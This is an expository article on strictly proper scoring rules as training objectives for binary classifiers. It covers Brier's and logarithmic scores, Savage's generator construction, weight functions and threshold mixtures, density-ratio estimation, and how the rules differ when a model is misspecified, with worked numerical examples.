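# Strictly proper scoring rules as objectives for binary classification: what they guarantee, which are concave in the density ratio, and how to choose one

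## Predicting a yes-or-no outcome and scoring the prediction

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast after the event. For example, if a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain, the formula turns that forecast and the day's actual weather into a number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best average score only by announcing the true probability. Infinitely many formulas have this property. Machine learning uses them, mostly under the name of loss functions, to train classifiers, which are programs that take an input and estimate the probability that it belongs to one of two classes. Every strictly proper rule has the same ideal solution, but the choice of rule still matters because the rules score imperfect predictions differently and some become unusable when the model contains hidden variables.

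In binary classification, each input x, such as a patient's test results, has a label that is either 1 (ill) or 0 (healthy). Usually x does not determine the label, since two patients with identical results can differ in their health. The most one can hope to learn from x is then η(x), the actual probability that the label is 1 given x. Statisticians call η(x) the true posterior because it is the probability after one has looked at x. Nobody observes η(x) directly. A practitioner has labeled examples and a model with adjustable parameters that outputs a predicted probability μ(x). Training adjusts the parameters to bring μ close to η.

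Estimating η(x) is a more ambitious task than sorting inputs into two classes. A clinic that treats everyone whose risk exceeds 30% only needs to know whether each patient's η(x) is above 0.3, whereas a good estimate of η(x) can be used with any threshold. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, point out that most classification methods estimate probabilities anyway, because the criteria they optimise in place of the error rate are exactly those used for probability estimation. The one real exception they find is support vector machines, which estimate the boundary between the classes directly.

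### From weather forecasts to classifiers

The idea of scoring probabilities comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau complained that the grading systems of the day tempted forecasters into "hedging", since it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the grade than to analyse the weather. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed adding the squared differences between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0) for "rain" and "no rain", then averaging these sums over all occasions. A perfect record scores 0 and the worst possible record scores 2.

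Under this formula, a forecaster gains nothing by feigning certainty. The paper's ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only that overall frequency, and could not tell one occasion from another, would have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Predicting "no rain" with certainty every time, the natural bluff because most occasions were dry, would have scored 0.6.

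Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property in 1956. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the theory of subjective probability, as a way to elicit beliefs. Paying people according to such a rule gives them a reason to state the probability they actually believe, because doing so maximizes their expected payment.

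Scoring rules can also be used to train a classifier, with a model in place of the forecaster. Honesty is no longer a concern, but the same mathematics applies. Training adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score, so a rule that gives better scores to exaggerated probabilities will produce a model that exaggerates its probabilities.

A scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome consists of two functions of μ, the predicted probability that the label is 1. The score is S1(μ) if the label turns out to be 1 and S0(μ) if it turns out to be 0. From here on, higher scores are better. In this notation, Brier's rule, halved and with its sign reversed, is S1(μ) = −(1−μ)² and S0(μ) = −μ².

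Many papers minimise losses, which are the negatives of scores, instead of maximising scores. Waghmare and Ziegel report that both conventions are in use and that most newer papers use losses. Switching between them reverses the sign, so a maximum becomes a minimum, a concave function becomes convex and a lower bound becomes an upper bound. Papers also differ in the argument they use for the second function. *Fully Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Zach, 2023) maximises scores, but writes the score for a 0 as a function of 1−μ, the predicted probability of a 0. Other papers label the two classes 1 and −1.

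### Sample averages and population averages

An objective is the single number that training tries to improve. Here it is the average score over examples. With N examples, the n-th having input xₙ and label yₙ, the sample average is

(1/N) Σ [ yₙ S1(μ(xₙ)) + (1−yₙ) S0(μ(xₙ)) ].

Since yₙ is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms survives for each example. If the examples all come independently from the same source and their number grows without end, this figure settles down to the population average,

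E[ η(x) S1(μ(x)) + (1−η(x)) S0(μ(x)) ],

where E stands for the average over inputs, each counted as often as it occurs. The labels have dropped out and η has taken their place, because among a great many examples that share the same x, a fraction η(x) carry the label 1. The bracket also concerns only one input at a time. To find the best prediction at x, one can forget about all the other inputs and maximise that bracket alone, provided the model is free to choose its prediction at each input separately.

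For an input with η = 2/3 and the quadratic scores above, predicting the true probability, μ = 2/3, gives an expected score of (2/3)(−1/9) + (1/3)(−4/9) = −2/9, or about −0.222. This is higher than the expected score from predicting 1/2, which is −0.25, or 1, which is about −0.333.

Propriety is a property of the population average, but training uses a sample average, which can favor the wrong prediction. Suppose that the data contain only three examples with this input. With probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, about 30%, all three labels are 1, and the prediction with the highest sample average is then μ = 1, which scores zero, the best possible score. A model flexible enough to fit this input separately will learn to predict 1, even though the scoring rule is proper. Waghmare and Ziegel say that it is "reasonable to expect" good estimates from the sample average, provided that suitable regularity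 conditions hold.

### Density ratios and odds

We can also derive η(x) from the distribution of inputs within each class and the frequency of each class. Let p1(x) be the density of x among examples with label 1, which measures how concentrated those examples are near x, and let p0(x) be the density among examples with label 0. Let π be the fraction of all examples that have label 1. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Reid and Williamson (2009) describe generating an example by flipping a coin that selects label 1 with probability π, then drawing x from the density for the selected class.

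Around a given x, examples with label 1 therefore turn up in proportion to π p1(x), and examples with label 0 in proportion to (1−π) p0(x). Bayes' rule takes the first as a share of the total:

η(x) = π p1(x) / [ π p1(x) + (1−π) p0(x) ].

If the two classes are equally frequent, π and 1−π are both 1/2 and cancel. Dividing top and bottom by p0(x), and writing r for the density ratio p1(x)/p0(x), leaves

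η = r/(1+r) and 1−η = 1/(1+r), so that r = η/(1−η).

The right-hand side of the last equation is called the odds. The same conversion turns the model's predicted probability μ into a predicted ratio r = μ/(1−μ), which is correct if μ is correct.

We use one example throughout. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each class, and 20 examples of class 1 and 10 of class 0 fall in a small region around x. The density ratio there is r = 2. Of the 30 examples in the region, 20 have label 1, so the probability of label 1 is 2/3. Dividing this by the probability of label 0, which is 1/3, gives the density ratio of 2 again.

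Unequal class frequencies change the formula but leave the ratio alone. Triple the number of class-0 examples to 3,000 and the region now holds 20 examples of class 1 and 30 of class 0. The density of each class is what it was, so r is still 2, yet the probability has dropped to 20/50 = 0.4. In general the odds equal r multiplied by π/(1−π). With ν for the number of class-0 examples per class-1 example, this becomes

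μ = r/(r+ν) and r = ν μ/(1−μ),

and with ν = 3 the second formula gives 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 2, as it should. Anyone who forgets the factor ν will read the ratio as 2/3 instead of 2, and will be wrong by the same factor of three at every input. Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, keeps ν in all the formulas for a practical reason: there class 0 consists of artificial samples, and the user decides how many to generate. Zach assumes a fair coin to keep the notation simple. The classes are equally frequent from here on unless the text says otherwise.

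Often a classifier is trained only to estimate the ratio. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) deals with scientific simulators, such as epidemic models, that can generate data y from parameters θ but offer no way to compute the probability p(y | θ). The method trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of θ and y from pairs in which the two are independent. By the derivation above, the odds for "matching" equal p(y | θ)/p(y), which is how many times as probable the data are under θ as on average, so the method can estimate this ratio without a formula for p(y | θ).

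Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, describes a general method that fits a classifier to the pooled samples by minimising an average loss, then converts its probabilities into density ratios. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that any proper scoring rule can be used for the first step, because that step estimates class probabilities.

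### Links and the logit

A neural network or a linear formula naturally produces a raw number s that can be anything from minus infinity to plus infinity, and a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. A link is an invertible map from the probability to the scale of the raw output, and its inverse turns raw outputs back into probabilities. The standard choice is the logit,

s = log( μ/(1−μ) ), with inverse μ = 1/(1+e^(−s)).

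A probability of 1/2 corresponds to s = 0, a probability of 2/3 to s = log 2 ≈ 0.693, and a probability of 1/3 to s ≈ −0.693. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) With equally frequent classes, the logit is log r, so a classifier with this link estimates the logarithm of the density ratio. With unequal classes, the logit is log r − log ν. Forgetting the factor of three then shifts the estimate of log r by a constant, log 3, which is easy to correct afterwards.

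Some methods use other links. Buja and colleagues show that boosting, which adds up many simple classifiers, in effect uses half the logit, so a probability of 2/3 corresponds to a raw output of about 0.347. One least-squares method that Zellinger discusses takes the raw output to be the ratio itself, with μ = s/(1+s), so 2/3 corresponds to 2. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, treat the scoring rule and the link as separate components of a training objective. This separation is useful because changing the link changes the course of training but not the best probability at each input.

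### Concave functions and Jensen's inequality

A function is concave if the straight line segment between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, as with an arch. It is convex if the segment never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. A function whose graph is a straight line is both. If a function has a second derivative, it is concave on any interval where that derivative is zero or negative, and convex on any interval where it is zero or positive.

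Jensen's inequality turns the picture into a statement about averages. If f is concave, then

f(average of the values) ≥ average of f(the values),

and for convex f the inequality points the other way. Take f = log and the two values 1 and 3, each with weight one half. Their average is 2, and log 2 ≈ 0.693. The average of log 1 = 0 and log 3 ≈ 1.099 is only 0.549. For the convex function f(r) = r² the order flips: the square of the average is 4, and the average of the squares is 5.

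The difference depends on how far apart the values are. For the logarithm, it is 0.144 with the values 1 and 3, but about 0.001 with 1.9 and 2.1, which have the same average. Adding a straight line to f does not change the difference, because a straight line's value at the average equals the average of its values. For f(r) = log r − r with the values 1 and 3, the two sides are −1.307 and −1.451, which are again 0.144 apart.

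Probabilities, ratios and logits can all describe the same prediction, but a function that is concave in one may not be concave in another. The logit, log r, is concave in the ratio r. As a function of the probability μ, it is concave below 1/2 and convex above. Averages also depend on the scale. The ratios 1 and 3 average to 2, which is a probability of 2/3, but the corresponding probabilities, 1/2 and 3/4, average to 5/8, which is a ratio of 5/3. For models with latent variables (unobserved quantities that must be summed out to get the density of x), the relevant scale is the ratio, because the sum enters through the density in the ratio's numerator. Zach therefore asks for scores that are concave in r.

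## Strictly proper scoring rules: definition and construction

Recall that the expected score of a prediction μ, when the label is 1 with probability η, is

η S1(μ) + (1−η) S0(μ).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every true probability η, predicting μ = η maximizes the expected score. It is strictly proper if μ = η is always the only prediction that does so. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, other predictions may tie with η.

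In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes regular if S1 and S0 are finite everywhere, except that S1(0) and S0(1) may be minus infinity. These are the scores a forecaster receives when an outcome they gave probability zero happens.

### Four rules at a probability of 0.7

The table below gives the expected scores of six predictions under four rules when η = 0.7. The logarithmic rule has S1(μ) = log μ and S0(μ) = log(1−μ). The quadratic rule is Brier's, halved and with its sign reversed, as before. Accuracy is 1 if μ is on the correct side of 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The last column is the absolute error with its sign reversed, S1(μ) = −(1−μ) and S0(μ) = −μ.

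| Prediction μ | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Accuracy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.795 | −0.30 | 0.3 | −0.54 |
| 0.6 | −0.632 | −0.22 | 0.7 | −0.46 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.21 | 0.7 | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.639 | −0.22 | 0.7 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.25 | 0.7 | −0.34 |
| 1 | −∞ | −0.30 | 0.7 | −0.30 |

The logarithmic and quadratic columns peak at 0.7, and 0.7 also scores higher than any prediction outside the six in the table. The expected quadratic score simplifies to −(μ−0.7)² − 0.21, which is largest only at μ = 0.7. The expected logarithmic score has slope 0.7/μ − 0.3/(1−μ), which is positive below 0.7 and negative above it. The same calculations work for any other η, so both rules are strictly proper.

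Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, predicting 0.7 maximizes expected accuracy, but so does every other prediction above 1/2, including 0.51 and 1.

Absolute error is improper. When η = 0.7, its expected score is −0.7 + 0.4μ, which increases until μ = 1. A forecaster maximizing this score should therefore claim certainty about anything more likely than not. The score has to compare μ with the label because η is not observed, and the expected distance between μ and the label is generally not smallest at μ = η, even though |μ−η| is. Buja and colleagues therefore treat absolute error as a criterion for finding the more likely class, not for estimating its probability.

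### A condition on the slopes

Checking a rule one η at a time would take forever. If S1 and S0 are differentiable, a single equation replaces most of the work. The slope of the expected score with respect to the prediction is η S1'(μ) + (1−η) S0'(μ). For a proper rule this slope must be zero at μ = η, since the maximum is there. As that holds for every η strictly between 0 and 1, we can write μ for both and get

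μ S1'(μ) + (1−μ) S0'(μ) = 0 for all μ between 0 and 1.

Buja and colleagues apply this first-order condition to penalties equal to the distance between μ and the label, raised to a power k. The condition reduces to (1−μ)^(k−2) = μ^(k−2), which holds for all μ only if k = 2, so squared error is the only proper choice in this family. When η = 0.7, the best prediction is about 0.845 with k = 1.5, which is too high, and about 0.604 with k = 3, which is too low.

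The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the slope is also zero at a minimum. Reversing the signs of the quadratic scores gives S1(μ) = (1−μ)² and S0(μ) = μ², which satisfy the equation although the true probability is now the worst possible prediction. To tell the two cases apart, rearrange the condition as

S1'(μ)/(1−μ) = −S0'(μ)/μ

and call the common value w(μ). This is the weight function of the rule. By definition,

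S1'(μ) = (1−μ) w(μ) and S0'(μ) = −μ w(μ),

and substituting these into the slope of the expected score leaves

(η−μ) w(μ).

If w is never negative, the expected score is non-decreasing in μ below η and non-increasing above it, so the rule is proper. If w is negative somewhere, μ = η does not maximise the expected score for values of η in that region. A differentiable rule is therefore proper exactly when it satisfies the first-order condition with w ≥ 0.

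The result comes from educational testing. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, first published in 1966, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (2025) studied tests in which students assign probabilities to the possible answers instead of picking one. They wanted scoring systems under which students at any level of knowledge do best by reporting their actual degrees of belief. For questions with two possible answers, they derived a necessary and sufficient condition for such systems and a method for generating practically unlimited numbers of them.

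Once S1 is fixed, the condition determines the slope of S0, and hence S0 up to a constant. Combining the reward for 1s from one rule with the penalty for 0s from another therefore may not give a proper rule.

### Savage's construction

A second way to build proper rules starts from the expected score of a correct prediction,

G(μ) = μ S1(μ) + (1−μ) S0(μ).

Differentiating gives S1(μ) − S0(μ) plus the left-hand side of the first-order condition, which is zero for a proper rule. So G' = S1 − S0. Together with the definition of G, that makes two equations for two unknowns, and their solution is

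S1(μ) = G(μ) + (1−μ) G'(μ) and S0(μ) = G(μ) − μ G'(μ).

This is Savage's representation. With it, one can choose G, called the generator, and compute the scores from it. Any convex G gives a proper rule, and any strictly convex G (one whose graph contains no straight segment) gives a strictly proper one.

The reason is visible in a picture. Draw the graph of G over the interval from 0 to 1, draw its tangent at the prediction μ, and extend the tangent across the whole interval. At the right-hand end the tangent has height S1(μ), and at the left-hand end it has height S0(μ), since those are the two formulas above. At an intermediate point η its height is

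G(μ) + (η−μ) G'(μ) = η S1(μ) + (1−η) S0(μ),

which is the expected score of predicting μ when the true probability is η. A convex function lies on or above all its tangents, so this height is at most G(η). The tangent at η itself reaches G(η). Hence predicting η is at least as good as predicting anything else. If G is strictly convex, the tangent at any other μ passes strictly below the graph at η, and predicting η is the only optimum.

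For the quadratic rule, G(μ) = −μ(1−μ). At μ = 0.9 it has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so the tangent runs from −0.81 at 0 to −0.01 at 1, which are S0(0.9) and S1(0.9). At 0.7 the tangent has height −0.25, as in the table, and the curve has height −0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the expected loss from predicting 0.9 instead of the true probability, 0.7. Statisticians call this difference the regret, and for the quadratic rule it is always (μ−η)². For the logarithmic rule it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is 0.154 here.

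Accuracy also fits this picture, with the larger of μ and 1−μ as its generator. This function is V-shaped with its corner at 1/2, so its tangents at 0.6 and 0.9 are the same line and those predictions receive the same score.

Conversely, every regular proper rule has a convex generator, and the proof needs no derivatives. For fixed μ, the expected score is a straight line in η. If the rule is proper, G(η) is the maximum of these lines at η, and a maximum of straight lines is convex. Where G has a corner, as it does for accuracy, several lines touch it without crossing it, and any of them can replace the tangent. Gneiting and Raftery prove the result rigorously for outcomes of any kind, not just binary ones. Waghmare and Ziegel state it for losses, so their version has a concave function in place of G.

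A scoring rule can be improper even if G(μ) = μ S1 + (1−μ) S0 is strictly convex. Absolute error gives G(μ) = −2μ(1−μ), which is strictly convex, but the rule is improper because its scores S1 and S0 are not the values at 1 and 0 of the tangent to G at μ. Applying Savage's formulas to this G gives S1 = −2(1−μ)² and S0 = −2μ², which is Brier's original rule with its sign reversed.

Adding a straight line a + bμ to G adds the constant a + b to S1 and the constant a to S0, which changes no comparison between predictions. Multiplying both scores by the same positive number also leaves every comparison unchanged. Waghmare and Ziegel call rules that differ only in these ways equivalent. The sum of two proper rules is also proper.

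Multiplying the two scores by different numbers can make a proper rule improper, and this can happen by accident. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. Consider a single occasion with a reference forecast of 0.2. The quadratic penalty of the reference is 0.64 if the event occurs and 0.04 if it does not, so dividing by it gives errors sixteen times as much weight when the event does not occur. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 then maximizes the expected skill score by announcing about 0.127. The distortion shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, because the denominator becomes an average that no single outcome affects much.

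### Every proper rule as a mixture of thresholds

Since G' = S1 − S0, differentiating again gives G''(μ) = (1−μ) w(μ) + μ w(μ) = w(μ). The weight function is therefore the curvature of the generator, and the two constructions agree because w ≥ 0 is equivalent to G being convex. When μ is close to η, the regret is approximately ½ w(η)(μ−η)², so a small error of a given size produces more regret near probabilities where w is larger.

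The weight can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. The clinic's policy of treating every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 30% is right if failing to treat an ill patient incurs a loss of 0.7 and treating a healthy one incurs a loss of 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.3(1−η) with treatment and 0.7η without it, and these are equal at η = 0.3. For a general threshold c, the cost-weighted misclassification score is −(1−c) when the label is 1 and μ ≤ c, −c when the label is 0 and μ > c, and 0 otherwise. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of c the prediction falls.

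Now combine these scores for all thresholds, giving the threshold c the weight w(c):

S1(μ) = −∫ (1−c) w(c) dc, over c from μ to 1,

S0(μ) = −∫ c w(c) dc, over c from 0 to μ.

Differentiating these integrals gives the slopes (1−μ) w(μ) and −μ w(μ), so the combination is the proper rule with weight w. For w = 2 the integrals are −(1−μ)² and −μ², which form the quadratic rule, so this rule averages over all thresholds with equal weight. For w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)) the integrals give the logarithmic rule, which places much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

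Buja and colleagues attribute the most general form of this representation to Mark Schervish, who showed in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule for a binary outcome is such a mixture. Replacing the function w with a measure, which can put positive weight on a single point, extends the representation to rules with jumps. Accuracy, for example, has all its weight at c = 1/2.

The mixture makes the regret easy to read. Suppose that η = 0.7 and the prediction is 0.9. For any threshold below 0.7 or above 0.9, both numbers lead to the same decision and the error costs nothing. For a threshold c in between, the prediction leads to the wrong decision, at an expected cost of c − 0.7. The regret is the total of these costs, weighted by w:

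∫ (c−0.7) w(c) dc, over c from 0.7 to 0.9.

With w = 2 this is 0.04, and with the logarithmic weight it is 0.154, the same figures as before.

It follows that a rule is strictly proper exactly when w has some mass on every open interval. If w had none between two probabilities, predicting one when the other was true would give the same expected score as predicting the truth. The weight can still be zero at isolated points. For example, w(μ) = (μ−½)² is zero at 1/2 but has mass on every open interval around it, so the rule is strictly proper.

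### Six strictly proper rules

| Rule | S1(μ), label 1 | S0(μ), label 0 | Generator G(μ) | Weight w(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −(1−μ)² | −μ² | −μ(1−μ) | 2 |
| Logarithmic | log μ | log(1−μ) | μ log μ + (1−μ) log(1−μ) | 1/(μ(1−μ)) |
| Spherical | μ/√(μ²+(1−μ)²) | (1−μ)/√(μ²+(1−μ)²) | √(μ²+(1−μ)²) | (μ²+(1−μ)²)^(−3/2) |
| Boosting | −√((1−μ)/μ) | −√(μ/(1−μ)) | −2√(μ(1−μ)) | ½ (μ(1−μ))^(−3/2) |
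| Log-ratio | log(μ/(1−μ)) | −μ/(1−μ) | μ log(μ/(1−μ)) − μ | 1/(μ(1−μ)²) |
| Linear-ratio | μ/(1−μ) | −½ (μ/(1−μ))² | ½ μ²/(1−μ) | 1/(1−μ)³ |

The spherical rule, named for its geometry, rescales the forecast vector (μ, 1−μ) to length one and uses the resulting coordinates as the two scores. The expected score therefore depends on the forecast only through the vector's direction, and it is largest when the vector points the same way as the vector of true probabilities.

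Boosting minimises an exponential function of its raw output, and Buja and colleagues obtained the boosting rule by converting that criterion to the probability scale. The last two rules in the table come from density ratio estimation. When the classes are equally frequent, the predicted ratio is μ/(1−μ), so the score for a label of 1 is the logarithm of the ratio under one rule and the ratio itself under the other. *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation* (Menon and Ong, 2016) lists the corresponding losses as KLIEP and LSIF, with weights that agree with those above.

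Such entries are worth checking by differentiation, because published tables contain errors. For the log-ratio rule, S1' = 1/(μ(1−μ)), and dividing by 1−μ gives a weight of 1/(μ(1−μ)²). Dividing S0' = −1/(1−μ)² by −μ gives the same weight. The table in Reid and Williamson's *Composite Binary Losses* pairs this weight with a loss of 2 log(1−μ) + μ/(1−μ) for the label 0. The derivative of that loss is (2μ−1)/(1−μ)², which is negative below 1/2. The loss for a 0 would then decrease as the predicted probability of a 1 rose from 0 to 1/2, which cannot happen under a proper rule. The entry is correct without the logarithmic term. Gneiting and Raftery make a sign error when they give the weight as −G''. They treat scores as rewards, so their G is convex and the weight is +G''.

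Other discrepancies are only differences of scale. The squared error has weight 1 in Reid and Williamson, who halve it, and weight 8 in Menon and Ong, who measure the error on a scale from −1 to 1. Buja and colleagues omit constant factors from the weights, so the quadratic weight is 1 instead of 2 and the boosting weight lacks its factor of ½.

Every weight in the table except the spherical rule's is a constant multiple of μ^(α−1) (1−μ)^(β−1) for some α and β. Buja and colleagues introduced weights of this form as the Beta family, named after the probability distribution with the same formula. The quadratic rule has α = β = 1, the logarithmic rule α = β = 0 and the boosting rule α = β = −½. The log-ratio rule has α = 0 and β = −1, and the linear-ratio rule α = 1 and β = −2.

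Under the log-ratio and linear-ratio rules, the reward S1 grows without limit as μ approaches 1, so neither rule is regular in Gneiting and Raftery's sense. In 2005 Buja and colleagues knew of no proposed loss without a lower bound, which is the equivalent property for losses. The integral for S1 over thresholds from μ to 1 is infinite, so the mixture has to start from a fixed prediction inside the interval and describe only differences in score. Both rules are still strictly proper for η strictly between 0 and 1, because the penalty S0 falls fast enough to outweigh the reward. Under the log-ratio rule with η = 0.7, for example, the expected score is 0.7 log r − 0.3 r with r = μ/(1−μ), and its only maximum is at r = 7/3, which is μ = 0.7. If η is exactly 1, the expected score keeps rising as μ approaches 1 and has no finite maximum.

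### Symmetric and asymmetric rules

A rule is symmetric if S1(μ) = S0(1−μ), so that swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the score. For example, a prediction of 0.8 gets the same score when the outcome is 1 as a prediction of 0.2 gets when the outcome is 0. The first four rules in the table are symmetric.

Reid and Williamson, who require a perfect prediction to have zero loss, show that a rule is symmetric, meaning S1(μ) = S0(1−μ), if and only if its weight is symmetric, meaning w(μ) = w(1−μ). Differentiating S1(μ) = S0(1−μ) gives (1−μ) w(μ) on the left and (1−μ) w(1−μ) on the right, where the minus sign from the chain rule cancels the one in S0' = −μ w, so the two weights are equal. Conversely, if the weights are equal, S1(μ) and S0(1−μ) have the same slope and differ at most by a constant, which the zero-loss requirement forces to be zero. Without that requirement, the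 constant can be nonzero. For example, G(μ) = μ² generates S1(μ) = 1 − (1−μ)² and S0(μ) = −μ², which is the quadratic rule with one point added whenever the outcome is 1.

Half of one score determines a symmetric proper rule, up to a shared constant. Given S0 for predictions below 1/2, its slope gives w there, reflection about 1/2 gives w above 1/2, and integration gives the rest of both scores. In one of Reid and Williamson's examples, the loss when the outcome is 0 is 1/(1−μ) for predictions μ up to 1/2, which is the log-ratio penalty plus one. Above 1/2, symmetry makes the loss 2 + log(μ/(1−μ)), which grows far more slowly than the log-ratio penalty.

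The log-ratio rule is asymmetric, with a weight of about 12.3 at μ = 0.1 and 111 at μ = 0.9, a ratio of 9. The linear-ratio rule is more asymmetric, with weights of about 1.37 and 1,000, a ratio of 729. Both rules therefore penalize a small error much more when the predicted probability of a 1 is large than when it is small. Whether this is desirable depends on the application. Gneiting and Raftery cite the decision analyst Robert Winkler, who argued that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately and that some situations call for asymmetric ones. Any strictly convex G that changes when μ and 1−μ are swapped gives an asymmetric rule.

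## What strict propriety guarantees, and on which premises

Strict propriety is defined for one probability at a time, and a short theorem extends it to a classifier's predictions over a population of inputs. Suppose the rule is strictly proper and the average of G(η(x)) over the inputs is finite. Then, among all functions μ(x) with values between 0 and 1, the true posterior η(x) maximises the population average of the score, and any other maximiser differs from η only on a set of inputs of probability zero.

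The proof starts with a fixed input x. By strict propriety, the expected score there is at most G(η(x)), and it reaches that value only if μ(x) = η(x). Averaging over the inputs, no predictor can score above E[G(η(x))], and η scores exactly that. If another predictor reaches the same average, its shortfalls from G(η(x)) are never negative and average to zero, so they are zero except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Outside that set, the prediction equals η(x). Predictions on the set don't affect the average. For example, if x is a blood pressure measured on a continuous scale, changing the prediction at one exact value leaves the average unchanged.

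The proof works for any distribution of inputs, but it requires that each input's prediction can be chosen separately. Buja and colleagues state this premise as a "sufficiently rich" class of functions, and real models violate it more often than the other premises.

### How far a predictor falls short

The tangent picture gives a formula for the regret at a single input:

D(η, μ) = G(η) − G(μ) − (η−μ) G'(μ).

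This is the Bregman divergence of G, a kind of distance that any convex function generates. It need not be symmetric: the logarithmic regret of 0.154 for predicting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 becomes 0.116 if the two numbers swap places. Averaging over inputs gives

population score of μ = E[G(η(x))] − E[D(η(x), μ(x))].

The first term depends only on the source of the data, so maximising the score is the same as minimising the average divergence from the true posterior.

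By the same equation, one cannot tell from a classifier's score how close it is to η without knowing the first term. An average logarithmic score of −0.611 is what a perfect classifier gets if every input has η = 0.7, but it is poor if x determines the label, because a perfect classifier then scores 0. The difference between two classifiers' scores is easier to interpret because the first term cancels.

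### Correct decisions at every threshold

The guarantee can also be stated in terms of decisions alone. Suppose a user acts when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold c. Reid and Williamson call a rule classification calibrated at c if, for every true probability η other than c, predicting c or any value on the opposite side of c from η falls short of the best expected score by at least some fixed margin. They prove that a rule is classification calibrated at every c between 0 and 1 exactly when it is strictly proper.

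One direction holds because the expected score falls as μ moves away from η. The best prediction on the wrong side of c is therefore c itself, which scores less than η. For the other direction, any prediction μ different from η is on the wrong side of some threshold between the two, so it cannot be the best prediction. If a best prediction exists, it must therefore be η.

Maximising accuracy guarantees optimal decisions only at the threshold c = 1/2, so the resulting classifier may be useless to a clinic that treats patients whose risk is above 30%. A predictor that maximises a strictly proper score over all predictors gives optimal decisions at every clinic's threshold.

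### A model that cannot express the true probabilities

If the model class doesn't contain η, every available predictor has some regret, and which one has the least depends on the rule. For example, suppose two equally frequent inputs have η = 0.1 and η = 0.6, and the model has one parameter t and must predict t at the first input and 2t at the second. The correct predictions have a ratio of 6, but the model fixes the ratio at 2.

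Multiplying the slope of the expected score at each input, (η−μ) w(μ), by dμ/dt, which is 1 at the first input and 2 at the second, and adding up gives the condition for the best t:

(0.1−t) w(t) + 2 (0.6−2t) w(2t) = 0.

Under the quadratic rule w is constant, so the condition is 1.3 − 5t = 0 and t = 0.26. Under the logarithmic rule w(μ) = 1/(μ(1−μ)), and clearing denominators leaves 4t² − 3.8t + 0.7 = 0. Its roots are 0.25 and 0.7, and only the first gives two valid probabilities. The log-ratio weight leads to the cubic 6t³ − 9t² + 4.6t − 0.7 = 0, with a root near 0.266. For the linear-ratio rule the condition becomes

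(0.1−t)(1−2t)³ + 2 (0.6−2t)(1−t)³ = 0,

which a numerical search solves at about 0.290.

| Rule | Prediction where η = 0.1 | Prediction where η = 0.6 | w(2t)/w(t) at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic | 0.260 | 0.520 | 1 |
| Log-ratio | 0.266 | 0.533 | 1.23 |
| Linear-ratio | 0.290 | 0.580 | 4.8 |

Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.3, raising t makes the first prediction worse and the second better. The last column shows how heavily each rule weights errors at the second prediction relative to the first. The larger that number, the closer the second prediction comes to 0.6 and the worse the first becomes.

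All four rules are strictly proper and their optima are exact, yet they lead to different decisions. If a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk exceeds 28%, only the linear-ratio fit leads it to treat the patients whose true risk is 10%. If the threshold is 55%, only the linear-ratio fit leads it to treat the patients whose true risk is 60%.

No value of t separates the two groups at every threshold, because a threshold of 0.5 requires t to be above 0.25 and a threshold of 0.15 requires it to be at most 0.15. Buja and colleagues make the general point that a biased model may have a good fit for each threshold even if no single fit is good at all of them.

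The optimum now also depends on how often each input occurs, which did not matter in the theorem. If the second input occurs three times as often as the first, the quadratic optimum moves from 0.260 to about 0.285, nearly as large a change as switching to the linear-ratio rule causes.

Strictly proper rules can still give the same predictions when the model is wrong. Suppose the model must predict the same number c for both inputs. The average of 0.1 and 0.6 is 0.35, so the population average is 0.35 S1(c) + 0.65 S0(c). This is the expected score of forecasting c for an event with probability 0.35, so every strictly proper rule gives c = 0.35. Similarly, if a decision tree's splits are fixed, the best prediction in each leaf under every such rule is the average of η over the inputs in that leaf. The results can differ between rules only if the model ties different predictions together, as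 t and 2t do.

### Finite samples, local optima and infinite scores

With a finite sample, the observed labels replace η in the objective, and the consequences depend on the rule. Suppose all three training labels at the earlier input with η = 2/3 are 1. A flexible model trained with either the quadratic or the logarithmic rule then predicts 1. On new data at this input, the expected score of that prediction is −1/3 under the quadratic rule and minus infinity under the logarithmic rule. Under the log-ratio and linear-ratio rules, the sample average has no maximum because S1 is unbounded above.

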